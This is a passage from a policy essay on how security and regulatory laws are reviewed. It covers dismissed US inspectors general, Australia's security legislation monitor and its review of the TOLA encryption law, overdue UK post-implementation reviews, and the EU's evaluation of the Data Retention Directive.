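On 24 January 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. They included those at the departments of Defense, State and Agriculture. Three days earlier, it had told the privacy board's Democratic members to resign. Horowitz kept his post at the Justice Department until June, when he left to become inspector general of the Federal Reserve.

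A president may dismiss an inspector general, but the law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed, case-specific reasons. Trump gave neither when he dismissed a group of inspectors general. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law. She declined to reinstate them because he could dismiss them again after 30 days' notice. The notice rule gives Congress time to object but does not protect the inspector general's job, and *Trump v. Slaughter* would probably prevent Congress from adding much stronger protection.

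The dismissals did not close any of the offices, and career staff can finish an audit under an acting head. But an acting head who hopes for a permanent appointment may be reluctant to open an inquiry that embarrasses the White House. The Page review and the work that followed it depended on an inspector general's decision to investigate.

A statutory order leaves less to that choice. The 2024 Act that renewed section 702 required the Justice Department's inspector general to report on the FBI's searches for Americans in the data. In October 2025, after Horowitz had left, his former office reported that the widespread improper searches of earlier years had stopped. The FBI used 7,413 search terms in the year to November 2025. That total counts each name or email address once, however often agents searched for it. According to ODNI's latest report, at least 3,934 of the terms concerned Americans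 who were targets or subjects of an FBI investigation, and 786 were mainly meant to protect the person named. Lawyers from the department's National Security Division also reviewed samples of searches at field offices and found no case where agents had failed to label a search made only for evidence of a crime.

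## Australia's security legislation monitor and the encryption law

The American auditors checked whether the FBI had obeyed its rules, but Congress did not ask them to judge the rules themselves. Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, a senior lawyer who reviews terrorism and security laws, has a legal duty to do that, and must decide whether the country still needs each law. In 2020 the monitor, James Renwick, reviewed a law that lets the authorities order technology companies to help them access encrypted data. He concluded that Australia needed the law but that the wrong people were approving its compulsory orders.

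### The mandate

Parliament created the office in 2010, modelling it on Britain's Independent Reviewer. Several inquiries had called for it, including one into the case of Mohamed Haneef, a doctor whom police had wrongly arrested under terrorism law. Ireland has since created a similar post, the Independent Examiner of Security Legislation, under a 2024 Act.

According to *Bills Digest no. 65 2013–14* (Barker, 2014), a briefing for members of parliament, the monitor reviews how the laws work and what effects they have, and considers whether they contain appropriate safeguards and remain proportionate to the threat and necessary. A law is necessary if the authorities could not manage with the powers they already have. It is proportionate if the threat is serious enough to justify its effect on people's rights. A law that meets both tests when it passes can fail them ten years later if the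 threat has receded.

This brief is much wider than the one Lord Shackleton received in Britain in the 1970s, which required him to accept that terrorism laws were needed. The Act also explicitly requires the monitor to assess whether the authorities are using these laws for matters unrelated to terrorism and national security.

The monitor can hold public or private hearings, summon witnesses and demand documents, whereas Britain's reviewer depends on officials' cooperation. The *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2014) also provides for evidence on oath and creates offences to enforce these powers. Renwick held hearings on the encryption law in February 2020. He presided over one in Canberra with a lawyer assisting him, much as a judge would at a public inquiry (INSLM, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2020).

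### Recommendations without replies

The Act took effect in April 2010, but the government took a year to appoint the first monitor, the barrister Bret Walker. He listed 63 issues to examine during his term, and in December 2012 he made 21 recommendations. Three of them would have repealed major powers:

- **Control orders**, which let a court restrict where a person goes and whom they meet, without convicting them of anything.
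- **Preventative detention orders**, which let police hold someone without charge for a short time to prevent an attack or preserve evidence.
- **Questioning and detention warrants**, which let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, hold people while it questioned them.

Walker found control orders in their existing form "not effective, not appropriate and not necessary", according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2013). He thought they might be justified for convicted terrorists who were still dangerous at the end of their sentences.

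A year later, Walker had received no apparent response to any of the 21 recommendations. Extracts from his third report, reproduced in barnoldlaw (2013), show that he was most troubled by the silence on his proposals to strengthen the law. He had recommended making it easier to obtain control orders against convicted terrorists after their release, and dropping the rule that ASIO could compel someone to answer questions only as a last resort. A government might ignore a call for repeal because it disagrees, but that does not explain why it would ignore proposals to give it more power. He wrote that the lack of any response raised "existential questions" about his role.

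Ministers also published his reports as late as the law allowed. According to The Conversation's *Non-response reduces security monitor’s role to window-dressing*, Julia Gillard's Labor government released the second report on budget day in May 2013, when few people would notice it, and the Coalition government elected that September also waited until the final day to table the third. Labor had the second report for almost nine months before the election, so the change of government may explain only part of the delay in replying.

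### The attempt to abolish the office

In March 2014 the Coalition introduced a bill to abolish the monitor as part of a "repeal day" meant to clear away unnecessary legislation. The Coalition expected abolition to save A$1.36 million over four years. Ministers said they still supported independent oversight but that other bodies could provide it, including parliamentary committees and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who checks the conduct of the intelligence agencies.

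Barker found this unconvincing. All but one of the bodies the government named already existed when Parliament created the monitor with support from both main parties. The Coalition had itself tried to set up a similar office in 2008. The Inspector-General mainly examines whether agencies obey the law, rather than whether the law is good. The government also argued that the monitor would soon have reviewed all the relevant laws. Jessie Blackbourn and Nicola McGarrity, legal scholars whom Barker quotes, replied that the job was meant to be continuous because "what is proportionate today may not be proportionate tomorrow".

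But Barker also conceded that abolition might make little practical difference, since governments had not responded to the monitor's reports. The government dropped the bill later in 2014, when it was preparing new laws to deal with Australians who had gone to fight in Syria and Iraq. It appointed Roger Gyles, a former judge, to succeed Walker.

### Detention for questioning and control orders

Parliament followed some of Walker's advice in those new laws. The Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment (Foreign Fighters) Act 2014 removed the last-resort test for ASIO's questioning warrants, as he had proposed. It also let courts make control orders against people convicted of terrorism offences, the group he had thought might justify such orders. But it kept control orders for everyone else. Control orders and preventative detention orders were due to expire at the end of 2015, and the Act extended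 both to 2018. Parliament has renewed them since, and in 2016 it lowered the minimum age for a control order from 16 to 14.

In December 2020, eight years after Walker's report, Parliament repealed ASIO's power to detain people for questioning. The 2014 Act had moved the power's expiry date from July 2016 to September 2018, and Parliament later extended it again. But Gyles repeated Walker's recommendation, and a parliamentary committee agreed in 2018. ASIO gave up little, because it had never used the detention power. It had used compulsory questioning, which the Act that abolished detention widened. Questioning warrants now covered spying and foreign interference as well as terrorism, ASIO could question terrorism suspects as young as 14, and the Attorney-General issued the warrants instead of a judge. ASIO still has the questioning power. In its reply to a committee report on a later bill,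 the Department of Home Affairs agreed in principle that a lawyer whom officials remove from questioning should receive written reasons.

The difference probably had more to do with how useful each power was than with Walker's arguments, which were equally strong on both. Courts had made only two control orders before 2014, but police wanted more once people began returning from Syria, while ASIO's detention power stayed unused. The two proposals to widen powers became law within two years of his report, but the one successful proposal to repeal a power took eight years and came with an expansion of powers elsewhere. British ministers were similarly quick to adopt the new powers Jonathan Hall suggested.

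### The encryption law

The Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018, usually called TOLA, was the government's response to encryption, which can make a suspect's messages unreadable even when police have a warrant to intercept them. Parliament passed it hastily on 6 December 2018, a day after a committee reported on the bill and the same day the government moved 167 amendments in the House of Representatives. Parliament also required the monitor to review the law's "operation, effectiveness and implications" as soon as practicable after its first 18 months (Federal Register of Legislation, 2018).

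TOLA applies to almost any company that provides an electronic service to someone in Australia, so it covers cloud providers as well as telephone companies and makers of messaging apps. It created three ways of getting a company's help. The table is based on INSLM's *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access)*, Renwick's review of the law, and the table's last column gives his proposals.

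| Instrument | What it does | Who issues or approves it | Renwick's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | Asks a company to help voluntarily | The head of the agency, by agreement with the company | No change, apart from a standard form |
| Technical assistance notice | Orders a company to give help it is already able to give | The head of the agency | A tribunal |
| Technical capability notice | Orders a company to build a new capability so that it can help | The Attorney-General, with the agreement of the Minister for Communications | A tribunal |

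Even with one of these instruments, an agency needs a separate warrant to read anyone's messages. The law also forbids agencies to make a company build a "systemic weakness", a flaw that would endanger other users' security. Companies worried about how officials would interpret that limit, because an investigator may see a change to a widely used product as narrow when an engineer would see it as a general vulnerability.

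### Renwick's findings

Renwick reported in mid-2020, before agencies had used some of the powers, so part of his review had to be a prediction. He found that nearly all of TOLA was necessary or likely to be, but he thought an aspect of the legal immunity for people who help ASIO voluntarily should be removed. He also wanted anti-corruption bodies to be able to use the three instruments.

Renwick concluded that TOLA would be proportionate and protect rights properly "if, but only if" the government carried out his central recommendations. The most important was that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, should decide on compulsory notices instead of agency heads and the Attorney-General. The tribunal would protect secret and commercially sensitive material, and could rule on technical questions such as whether a notice would create a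 systemic weakness. A retired judge, with the new title of Investigatory Powers Commissioner and access to technical advisers, would help to approve notices, monitor the system and issue guidelines. Renwick thought the cost would be minimal.

The government mainly argued that a second approval would add little, because a notice only makes usable what an agency can already collect under an independently approved warrant. Officials also said that the existing conditions on notices worked well. Renwick disagreed. He thought people needed stronger safeguards online than in the physical world, partly because a technical change can have wide, unpredictable effects. At a public hearing, Peter Leonard of the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, added that such measures can damage the trust of people unconnected to an investigation. A warrant concerns a particular suspect,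 so the judge who grants it has no reason to consider a company's other customers. Under TOLA, the officials seeking the help, or their ministers, weigh the risk to those customers.

Nearly everyone outside government who made a submission on the point agreed with him. Several said their main concern about the notices was that nobody independent took part in the decision.

### The government's reply and the law in 2026

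Parliament's joint committee on intelligence and security, the PJCIS (2020), had asked Renwick for the report and published it on 10 July 2020. According to the law firm Holding Redlich, the Attorney-General said the government would not respond until the committee had finished its own review. He added only that TOLA had been critical to protecting national security. The committee was due to finish by 30 September 2020, but its *Review of the amendments made by the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment* (2021) did not appear until December 2021.

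The PJCIS recommended keeping the powers. Many of its 29 recommendations were for extra safeguards and oversight. Its chair, Senator James Paterson, said in the announcement of the report, *Review of TOLA Assistance and Access Regime*, that some of the industry's worst fears had not come true. The announcement did not mention independent approval of notices. One of the committee's smaller recommendations was to make clear that agencies could not serve a notice on an individual employee instead of the company.

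The committee also left out Renwick's proposal to expand the law by extending the powers to state and territory anti-corruption bodies. The government had introduced a bill to do this in February 2019, but it lapsed at that year's election. iTnews' *Gov holds off extending encryption powers to anti-corruption bodies* reported that ministers then appeared to abandon the idea. Labor members of the committee called the change of mind politically motivated, because the government was also delaying a national anti-corruption commission.

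Labor had been the party most likely to adopt Renwick's main proposal. It helped to pass TOLA in 2018. But before the 2019 election its legal affairs spokesman, Mark Dreyfus, promised to require judicial oversight of the notices, according to iTnews' *Australia's anti-encryption laws stay unchanged*. Labor lost that election but won the next one, in 2022, and Dreyfus served as Attorney-General for three years without making the change.

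In 2026 agency heads and the Attorney-General still appear to control the compulsory notices. In 2024 the new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the tribunal Renwick wanted to use. A 2025 bill has almost the same name as TOLA, but the Acts it amends, as listed in PJCIS (2025), do not include the one that contains the notices. By Renwick's test, a law without independent approval does not protect rights properly, even though Parliament was right to pass it.

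Governments can also delay a reply until it seems pointless. The Australian government answered a different committee report, on a 2020 intelligence oversight bill, only after Parliament had passed a replacement for the bill in November 2025. In *Government response to the Advisory Report on the Intelligence Oversight and Other*, Michelle Rowland, who succeeded Dreyfus as Attorney-General, wrote that "given the passage of time" a substantive response was no longer appropriate.

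Walker's complaint has led to a firmer deadline for publication but apparently not to a duty on the government to reply. INSLM, the monitor's office, lists the main changes to its Act since 2010 as orders to carry out particular reviews, a timetable for tabling reports and legal protection for staff. According to INSLM's *Annual Reports*, the Attorney-General must now table an annual report within 15 sitting days or 30 calendar days, whichever is sooner. Under that rule, Walker's report of December 2012, which Gillard held until budget day in May, would have come out in January, though she would still have been free to ignore it.

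## Post-implementation reviews of UK regulations

The UK departments responsible for post-implementation reviews of business regulations often write them late or not at all. Bret Walker, by contrast, complained that Australian ministers did not answer reports he had already delivered. The UK reviews cover subjects as varied as honey and spaceflight, and they show how a review duty works for ordinary rules that attract little public attention and have no named reviewer.

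### What the 2015 Act requires

Sections 28 to 32 of the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* cover secondary legislation, the rules that ministers make under powers in an Act of Parliament. A minister who makes or amends such rules for businesses or voluntary bodies must either include a clause requiring a review or publish a statement that such a clause would not be appropriate. The duty does not cover taxes, procurement, grants, rules that will expire within five years or rules that an existing clause already requires to be reviewed. It also does not cover requirements in an Act itself, so a compute threshold in an Act would need its own review clause.

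Where there is a review clause, the minister must publish the first report within five years of the rule taking effect, and further reports at least every five years after that. Each report must:

1. set out what the regulation was meant to achieve
2. assess how far it has achieved this
3. assess whether those objectives are still appropriate
4. if they are, assess how far a less onerous regulation could achieve them

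Ministers can opt out if a review would be disproportionate to the regulation's economic impact, or undesirable for policy reasons such as an exceptional need for long-term certainty. A regulation remains valid even if the minister neither included a review clause nor published a statement. The Act sets no penalty for a missed review.

### Who writes the reviews and who checks them

The department that made the rule also reviews it. According to the government's *Supplementary Guide*, a policy official usually leads the review and often writes the report, with help from analysts. The report recommends renewing, amending, removing or replacing the regulation. The effort put into a review depends largely on the regulation's cost to business. A regulation with a net cost of more than £50 million a year probably needs substantial research, while one below £10 million normally gets a quick in-house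 review using data that officials already have. Officials may do more if the rule is novel or contentious.

According to its *Membership* page, the Regulatory Policy Committee is an advisory body of eight independent experts, sponsored by the business department, that gives opinions on whether reviews are fit for purpose. It judges whether the evidence supports a review's recommendation but cannot make a department change the rule.

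According to its report *Defra improves performance on Post Implementation Reviews, but other departments lag behind* (2025), the Regulatory Policy Committee examines a review only if the original regulation's expected impact on business exceeded a threshold, which was £5 million a year and is now £10 million. Defra, the environment department, published 64 reviews between the start of 2023 and February 2025, and the committee had scrutinised ten of them.

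### Late and missing reviews

Departments have completed fewer than 40 percent of reviews by the deadline. In April 2025, at the government's request, the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) published its first list of overdue reviews by department. *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025) lists 85 overdue reviews. The committee's chair, Stephen Gibson, also wrote to the heads of the eight departments with four or more, asking them to catch up.

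The number of overdue reviews fell to 47 by December (Regulatory Policy Committee, *Post-implementation reviews*, 2025). It was still 47 in May 2026 because new reviews became overdue as quickly as departments completed old ones (Regulatory Policy Committee, *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews*, 2026). By 24 November it was 40 (Gibson, *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, 2026).

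| Department | April 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 36 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Environment (Defra) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Business and trade | 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Energy | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Housing | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Science and technology | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Treasury | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Health | no comparable figure | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Food Standards Agency | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | 6 | 6 |
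| All departments, including others | 85 | 47 | 47 | 40 |

The science and technology department, then responsible for AI policy, promised to clear its five overdue reviews by April 2026 but missed the deadline. The four still overdue that month concerned copyright and telecommunications, according to *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026). The government broke up the department that summer. A new business and science department inherited two of its overdue reviews, and a new digital and culture department had three, which it apparently also inherited. The table counts all five under science and technology.

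The total can fall without officials writing more reviews. One of the science department's regulations left the list because new legislation had superseded it, and one of the Treasury's left because another body already reviewed it every year.

Defra's record shows that a department can clear a large backlog. In March 2023 the Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog, reported that the government had failed to publish at least 80 reviews of environmental measures. The Regulatory Policy Committee put Defra's share at 56. Defra mentioned more than 40 in a statement to Parliament on the day of the report, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023). The department blamed the demands of Brexit and the pandemic but called its failure "unacceptable".

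Defra then set a deadline for each overdue review, built a digital tracking tool and had officials report regularly to its most senior civil servant, according to its *OEP PIR report government response*. It also brought in outside lawyers to check that it had found every review it owed. Defra published 25 reviews in 2023 and 37 in 2024. It missed its target of clearing the backlog by the end of 2024, but had no overdue reviews by November 2026.

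Publicity probably caused much of the improvement, although the government was also looking for regulations to simplify. Defra might have recovered without it once Brexit and the pandemic took up less of its time, but those pressures had eased for other departments too, and in February 2025 the committee still saw no significant increase in reviews from most of them. After the committee published the league table that April, the transport department cut its backlog from 36 to 9 in under eight months.

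### Why departments skip reviews

Gibson and Kenche (2023) tried to explain the missing reviews in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, a paper for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. They argue that ministers and civil servants advance their careers with new policies, so reviewing old ones brings them little benefit. Reviews are important but never urgent, so busy staff put other work first. A review may find that nothing needs to change, or recommend a change for which Parliament has no time. It may also expose mistakes by serving ministers or their colleagues.

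Departments also face no real penalty for missing a review. Someone could ask a court to intervene, but few people have both the money and a reason to. When Defra's minister admitted to Parliament that the department had not met its obligations, all she had to do was promise that it would improve.

Gibson wrote the paper in a personal capacity, but he may overestimate the value of these reviews because he leads a body that exists partly to promote them. His account of the incentives still fits what happened later. The backlog grew while the legal duty stayed the same, then shrank when outsiders began naming the departments responsible.

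Australia completes close to 100 percent of its required reviews, according to Gibson and Kenche. A central office publishes a list of late reviews, and the prime minister presses the ministers responsible. However, Australia requires reviews mainly for regulations that have a substantial or widespread economic impact or were introduced without an adequate impact assessment, so its departments probably have fewer to write.

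An expiry date would put more pressure on departments than publicity does. Under a policy that Britain's coalition government adopted after 2010, departments had to review some regulations within five years, and those regulations expired within seven unless ministers renewed them. This gave a department that wanted to keep a rule a reason to review it. Ministers can still add expiry dates but do not have to. However, too many rules could expire at once. In 2022 the government proposed that thousands of laws inherited from the EU should expire by the end of 2023 unless ministers acted to keep them. Officials could not have reviewed so many in time, and the government eventually reduced the list to about 600, nearly all of them defunct or duplicated elsewhere.

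In March 2026 a Treasury official told members of Parliament that the government was considering whether to abolish the committee and was examining whether its work had slowed reforms (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt considers axing regulatory watchdog; signals no final decision*). Eight business groups objected (City AM, *Business groups warn against axing ‘fundamental’ red tape watchdog*). In October *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) proposed strengthening the committee instead, and having ministers decide every ten years whether to renew the costliest rules or let them expire.

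The committee was still publishing its findings in late November. By then the government had appointed a chair for its restored Better Regulation Executive, which will oversee a plan to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25 percent, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026).

### From finding to change

Even a good review may not lead to any change. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* (June 2026) described many cases in which a review produced good evidence for amending a regulation but nobody followed it up. It did not name or count the cases, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. The Act allows this to happen because the department's legal duty ends when it publishes the report. The committee wants every recommendation for change to come with an action plan, a timetable and a named official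 or team responsible.

The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Post Implementation Reviews* (2019), a collection of case histories, includes one review that identified a useful change. In 2011 new regulations altered the medical standards for drivers with diabetes. The transport department had to assess whether the new standards were working, but this was difficult because its original impact assessment had not set clear objectives.

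Officials discovered that the rule had an unintended effect. People who had attacks of low blood sugar only while asleep were losing their licences for at least a year, although they posed little danger on the road. The licensing agency recommended a ban of three to six months instead, and medical experts supported the change. The committee accepted that the evidence justified an amendment, but criticised the department for not measuring several important effects, including the effect on road safety. The rule had been too broad from the start, so the problem was a drafting mistake and not scope creep.

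More often, the committee's scrutiny improves the explanation without changing the rule. In 2012 the government reformed the scheme that protects customers when a holiday company fails, and predicted that a £2.50 charge would fall after two years. The charge didn't fall, and the committee judged the department's first review not fit for purpose because it didn't explain why. The department then showed that the scheme's fund had faced greater risks than expected and had run a deficit in its early years. The committee accepted the revised review, which still recommended renewing the regulation.

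### Whether the reviews test for scope creep

The four statutory questions concern a rule's objectives and burden. A department can answer all of them without comparing the people and activities the rule now covers with those lawmakers intended it to cover. Official guidance comes closer to this comparison by suggesting that departments consider whether a narrower rule could free some organisations from their obligations. The committee's case histories contain no example of a department doing so. According to the case histories, nearly all the reviews the committee had seen recommended renewal, and the few others recommended replacing one form of regulation with another. Many of those rules may have deserved renewal, but this record gives little reason to think that reviews often narrow regulation.

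Reviews under the Act could in principle catch regulations that expand through amendment. A minister who amends a regulation must include a review clause or publish a statement, unless an existing clause covers the amended provision. But when an amendment leads to a new review clause, the review report must set out the objectives of the amended regulation. A minister who widens a rule's purpose can therefore also change the standard reviewers judge it by. In its guidance, the committee partly corrects this by telling departments to take the purpose from the original impact assessment and not to restate it with hindsight.

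A review every five years could catch drift in a slow-moving field. But frontier training compute has recently doubled every six months, and at that pace it would grow about a thousandfold before the first report was due. Repurposing is even harder to detect through business costs. If officials find a new use for information that companies already supply, the companies may pay nothing extra, even though the consequences for their customers could be serious.

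Ministers may also expand a rule before anyone has reviewed it. In February 2021 ministers decided to double England's 5p plastic bag charge, which applied only to large shops, and extend it to small ones. Defra completed its review of the 5p charge three months later, and the committee rated the review not fit for purpose. Ministers made the change openly, so it does not meet Koops's definition of function creep, but the review came too late to inform their decision. The European Commission requires officials to evaluate a law before proposing to revise it.

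Gibson and Kenche see an obvious conflict of interest when departments review their own rules, and warn that officials may avoid collecting evidence that could embarrass them. The committee's checks reduce this risk only for the rules it sees. A customer identification rule for a few cloud providers might cost business less than £10 million a year. If so, the officials responsible for it would probably review it themselves, with no outside check unless they classed it as novel or contentious.

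## Review clauses in EU law and the Data Retention Directive

The European Union also leaves the review of a law largely to the body that drafted it. The European Commission proposes nearly all EU legislation, the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers amend and adopt it, and the Commission later evaluates it. The Data Retention Directive of 2006, a good test of this arrangement, made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications so that police could investigate serious crime. In 2011 the Commission reported that most countries allowed wider uses of the records, and it promised to revise the law. It never proposed a revision, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive.

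### How the EU evaluates its laws

An EU evaluation often begins with a review clause in the law, addressed to the Commission or the member states. Many laws also have a monitoring clause, which requires the Commission or national governments to track how the law operates and so provides figures for the review. *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018), by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, describes several kinds of review. The fullest is an evaluation, in which officials consider whether a law has been effective and efficient, still meets a need, fits with other EU policies, and has achieved more than countries could have achieved separately. A fitness check usually does the same for a group of related laws. An implementation report is narrower and covers how countries have written a directive into national law, which they must do because a directive sets aims and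 leaves each country to legislate.

None of these criteria directly concerns whether a law now applies to people or conduct that legislators did not have in mind. Evaluators can raise the issue when they compare a law's effects with its objectives, but they do not have to.

Officials from several Commission departments supervise each evaluation, and outside consultants often supply a study. Since 2015, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board has examined drafts of the major evaluations. At the time of the audit, it had seven full-time members, four from the Commission and three recruited from outside. In April 2016 it told officials reviewing the EU's two main nature conservation laws that their draft needed significant improvement, including better evidence on costs and benefits. The auditors thought the board's negative opinions showed it was independent in practice, but they worried that its secretariat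 was not separate from the Commission's own.

The Commission sends its reports to Parliament and the Council. Parliament has set up a unit in its research service to follow them. Stephenson (2017), in *Why Better Regulation Demands Better Scrutiny of Results*, dates the service's work on existing laws to November 2013. Since 2014 the service has published a checklist of review clauses, so that parliamentary committees can see which reports the Commission is due to send them. In a 2016 agreement, the three institutions promised to systematically consider including a review clause when they make laws, and to consider whether some laws should expire on a fixed date. The auditors pointed out that the agreement is not legally binding.

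### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors studied the four Commission departments responsible for the environment, industry and the single market, home affairs, and health and food safety. It examined 133 reviews from 2013 to 2016, of which 49 were evaluations or fitness checks and 84 were lighter reports. It also read all 34 laws initiated by these departments and adopted between July 2014 and the end of 2016.

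Of those 34 laws, 32 contained a review clause. The auditors called such clauses "frequently unclear" but did not count how many were. Legislators had asked for a "review", a "review of the functioning and effectiveness" or a "review of all elements", and the three institutions had no common definition of any of these. One law required a full evaluation after three years, while another required an implementation report, normally a simpler task, only after ten years. Nine of the 34 laws had no monitoring clause, so nobody had a specific duty to collect the evidence for a review.

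The Commission missed the deadline for 69 of the 85 reviews that the auditors checked for timeliness, by an average of just over a year, and it rarely explained the delay to Parliament or the Council. National governments caused some of the delay by being slow to apply a directive or to report on it. British departments have done better but still finish fewer than half of their reviews on time.

The auditors rated full evaluations more highly than other reviews. Every evaluation and fitness check had a steering group drawn from several departments, and the Commission formally assessed the quality of the outside studies. The lighter reports rarely had a steering group, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had no power to examine them, although at least 40 contained some evaluation. The evaluations and fitness checks were also slower, with an average delay of just over 16 months.

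Legislators seldom reacted quickly to the reports they received. Parliament responded to 17 of 77 within six months and the Council to 27, though both could use the reports later. The Commission also sometimes overlooked its own findings. In November 2013 its officials acknowledged in a fitness check that the official tests for car emissions might not represent real driving. Two months later, the Commission published an impact assessment for a new law on vehicle emissions, and the assessment took no account of this. In September 2015 the Dieselgate scandal broke, over diesel cars that polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory.

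### Changes since the audit

The Commission revised its guidelines in 2021, partly to distinguish evaluations more clearly from implementation reports. Parliament's latest checklist, *Review clauses in EU legislation* (Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2024), covers laws adopted between January 2022 and September 2024. Of the 240 adopted under the ordinary legislative procedure, 178 had a review clause, and 150 of those required a full review or evaluation rather than only monitoring or a progress report.

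Legislators most often left out review clauses when they acted quickly. Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke examined 37 emergency measures adopted in response to crises such as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and found that 28 had no review clause. Many crisis measures had also skipped the usual impact assessment, so officials had not studied their likely effects beforehand and had no duty to study their actual effects afterwards. The checklist, Parliament's main tool for tracking review clauses, lists what the Commission must review but not what it did about each clause, so it does not show whether a review led to any change.

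In April 2026 the European Commission announced further reforms in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). The Commission will standardise the wording of review clauses, which should help with the problem the auditors identified eight years earlier, and plans to use expiry dates where appropriate.

Other parts of the reform weaken the checks on new proposals. The law professor Alberto Alemanno explains in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that a "targeted" change to an existing law will need only a light impact assessment, on which the Regulatory Scrutiny Board will make recommendations instead of issuing a formal opinion. Targeted changes are those that make a law work better without significantly altering its objectives, and the Commission decides which changes qualify. Officials who wanted to widen a law step by step could describe each amendment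 in those terms. The board will also have no say on whether a proposal is urgent enough to skip the normal procedure. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group that Alemanno founded, adds that the reform does nothing to strengthen the board's independence. The Commission answers that lighter procedures will let it prepare impact assessments for more proposals, including some it would otherwise rush through without one.

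### The Data Retention Directive

Legislators adopted the directive after the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005. It required telephone and internet companies to keep traffic and location data for between six months and two years. The data showed who had contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said. The directive's stated purpose was to help authorities solve and prosecute serious crime, a term each country could define for itself.

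The directive also had an economic aim. Some countries already made companies store such data and others did not, so companies' costs differed between countries. Legislators therefore passed it as a single-market law. It regulated what companies had to store and left the rules on police access almost entirely to national governments. An older privacy directive still allowed countries to retain data for broader reasons, such as public security and fighting crime in general.

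Article 14 required the Commission to evaluate the directive by September 2010 and decide whether to amend it, with particular attention to the types of data and the storage periods. It did not single out the purposes for which police used the data. The evaluation appeared in April 2011, seven months late. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board did not yet exist to review it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) commented informally on a draft, and the Commission adopted several of his suggestions.

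### What the 2011 evaluation found

By then 22 of the 27 member states had a law in force to carry out the directive. The European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011) compares these laws. Ten countries had defined serious crime, but not in the same way. Ireland's definition covered offences punishable by at least five years in prison, while Luxembourg's threshold was one year. Four used the term without defining it. The other eight had gone beyond serious crime and stored data for use against any criminal offence, for crime prevention or for general security. France's purposes included protecting intellectual property, and Slovenia's included the state's "political and economic interests".

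Access to the data varied just as much. Police could obtain it in every country. Fourteen countries also gave access to intelligence services or the military, and six to tax or customs authorities. Eleven countries required a judge to approve every request, but two appeared to require only a written request.

Authorities made more than two million requests for retained data a year. In the 19 countries that supplied figures, this came to about 11 requests for every 100 recorded crimes of any kind, which is hard to reconcile with a power meant for serious crime. But the ratio exaggerates the number of investigations, because police in some countries, including Poland, had to send the same request to every mobile phone company. Poland reported more than a million requests in 2009. In 2008 France reported about 503,000 and Germany about 12,700. The Commission had no obvious explanation for such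 differences.

The directive required countries to provide statistics every year, but only nine could supply the full set for 2008 or 2009, and seven that had implemented the directive supplied none. Better compliance would not have solved the main problem, which was that governments did not have to report what crime each request concerned. They had to report only how often companies handed over data, how old the data was and how many requests failed. The Commission could therefore show that national laws permitted wider uses of the data, but not how common those uses were.

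The evidence on the data's value was also weak. The Commission called retention "a valuable tool" and relied mainly on cases and estimates from national governments, most of which wanted to keep the directive. Finland, for example, reported that the data had been important or essential in 56 percent of 3,405 requests. The Commission's examples showed that traffic data helped the police, but not how much of it companies would have kept without the directive. Sweden, which had not yet implemented the directive, also described serious cases in which stored traffic data had been crucial to a conviction, though companies there had no legal duty to keep it.

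EDRi's *Shadow evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (2006/24/EC)* (2011), by a network of digital rights groups, concluded that Europeans had gained nothing from the directive and had lost their privacy. That goes too far the other way, since some of the cases are convincing. In one, German police investigating the murder of an officer had no witness or forensic evidence and depended on records of a call the killer made after abandoning the victim's car.

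It is also uncertain how far the wider uses were scope creep. Some countries had such rules before 2006, and the older privacy directive allowed them. The Commission admitted that it could not easily separate the two directives' effects, and it had no figures from before 2006 for comparison. The clearest argument for calling it repurposing is that the Data Retention Directive guaranteed a large new supply of data for one purpose, and most national laws then allowed that data to be used for other purposes.

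### The revision that never came

The Commission said it "will propose a revision". It planned to study limits on the purposes of retention and on which authorities had access, shorter storage periods, and independent supervision of requests. Meanwhile it kept enforcing the existing text. That month it took Sweden to the Court of Justice for a second time for failing to implement the directive, and in May 2013 the Court ordered Sweden to pay €3 million. *Data Retention*, a briefing by the German think tank cep, had criticised the Commission for pursuing countries over a directive that the Commission itself considered inadequate.

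No proposal had appeared by 8 April 2014, when the Court annulled the directive in response to a case brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and a challenge from Austria. Several of the Court's objections concerned matters the Commission had examined three years earlier.

| Subject | What the Commission reported in 2011 | The Court's objection in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Most countries allowed uses beyond serious crime | The directive set no objective limit on which crimes were serious enough |
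| Access | Half of the 22 countries required a judge's approval for every request | The directive did not require a court or independent body to approve access |
| Storage period | About nine-tenths of the data was six months old or less when police first asked for it | The directive did not adjust the period to how useful each type of data was |
| People covered | Campaigners objected to storing everyone's data, but the Commission kept the principle | The directive covered people with no link, even a remote one, to serious crime |

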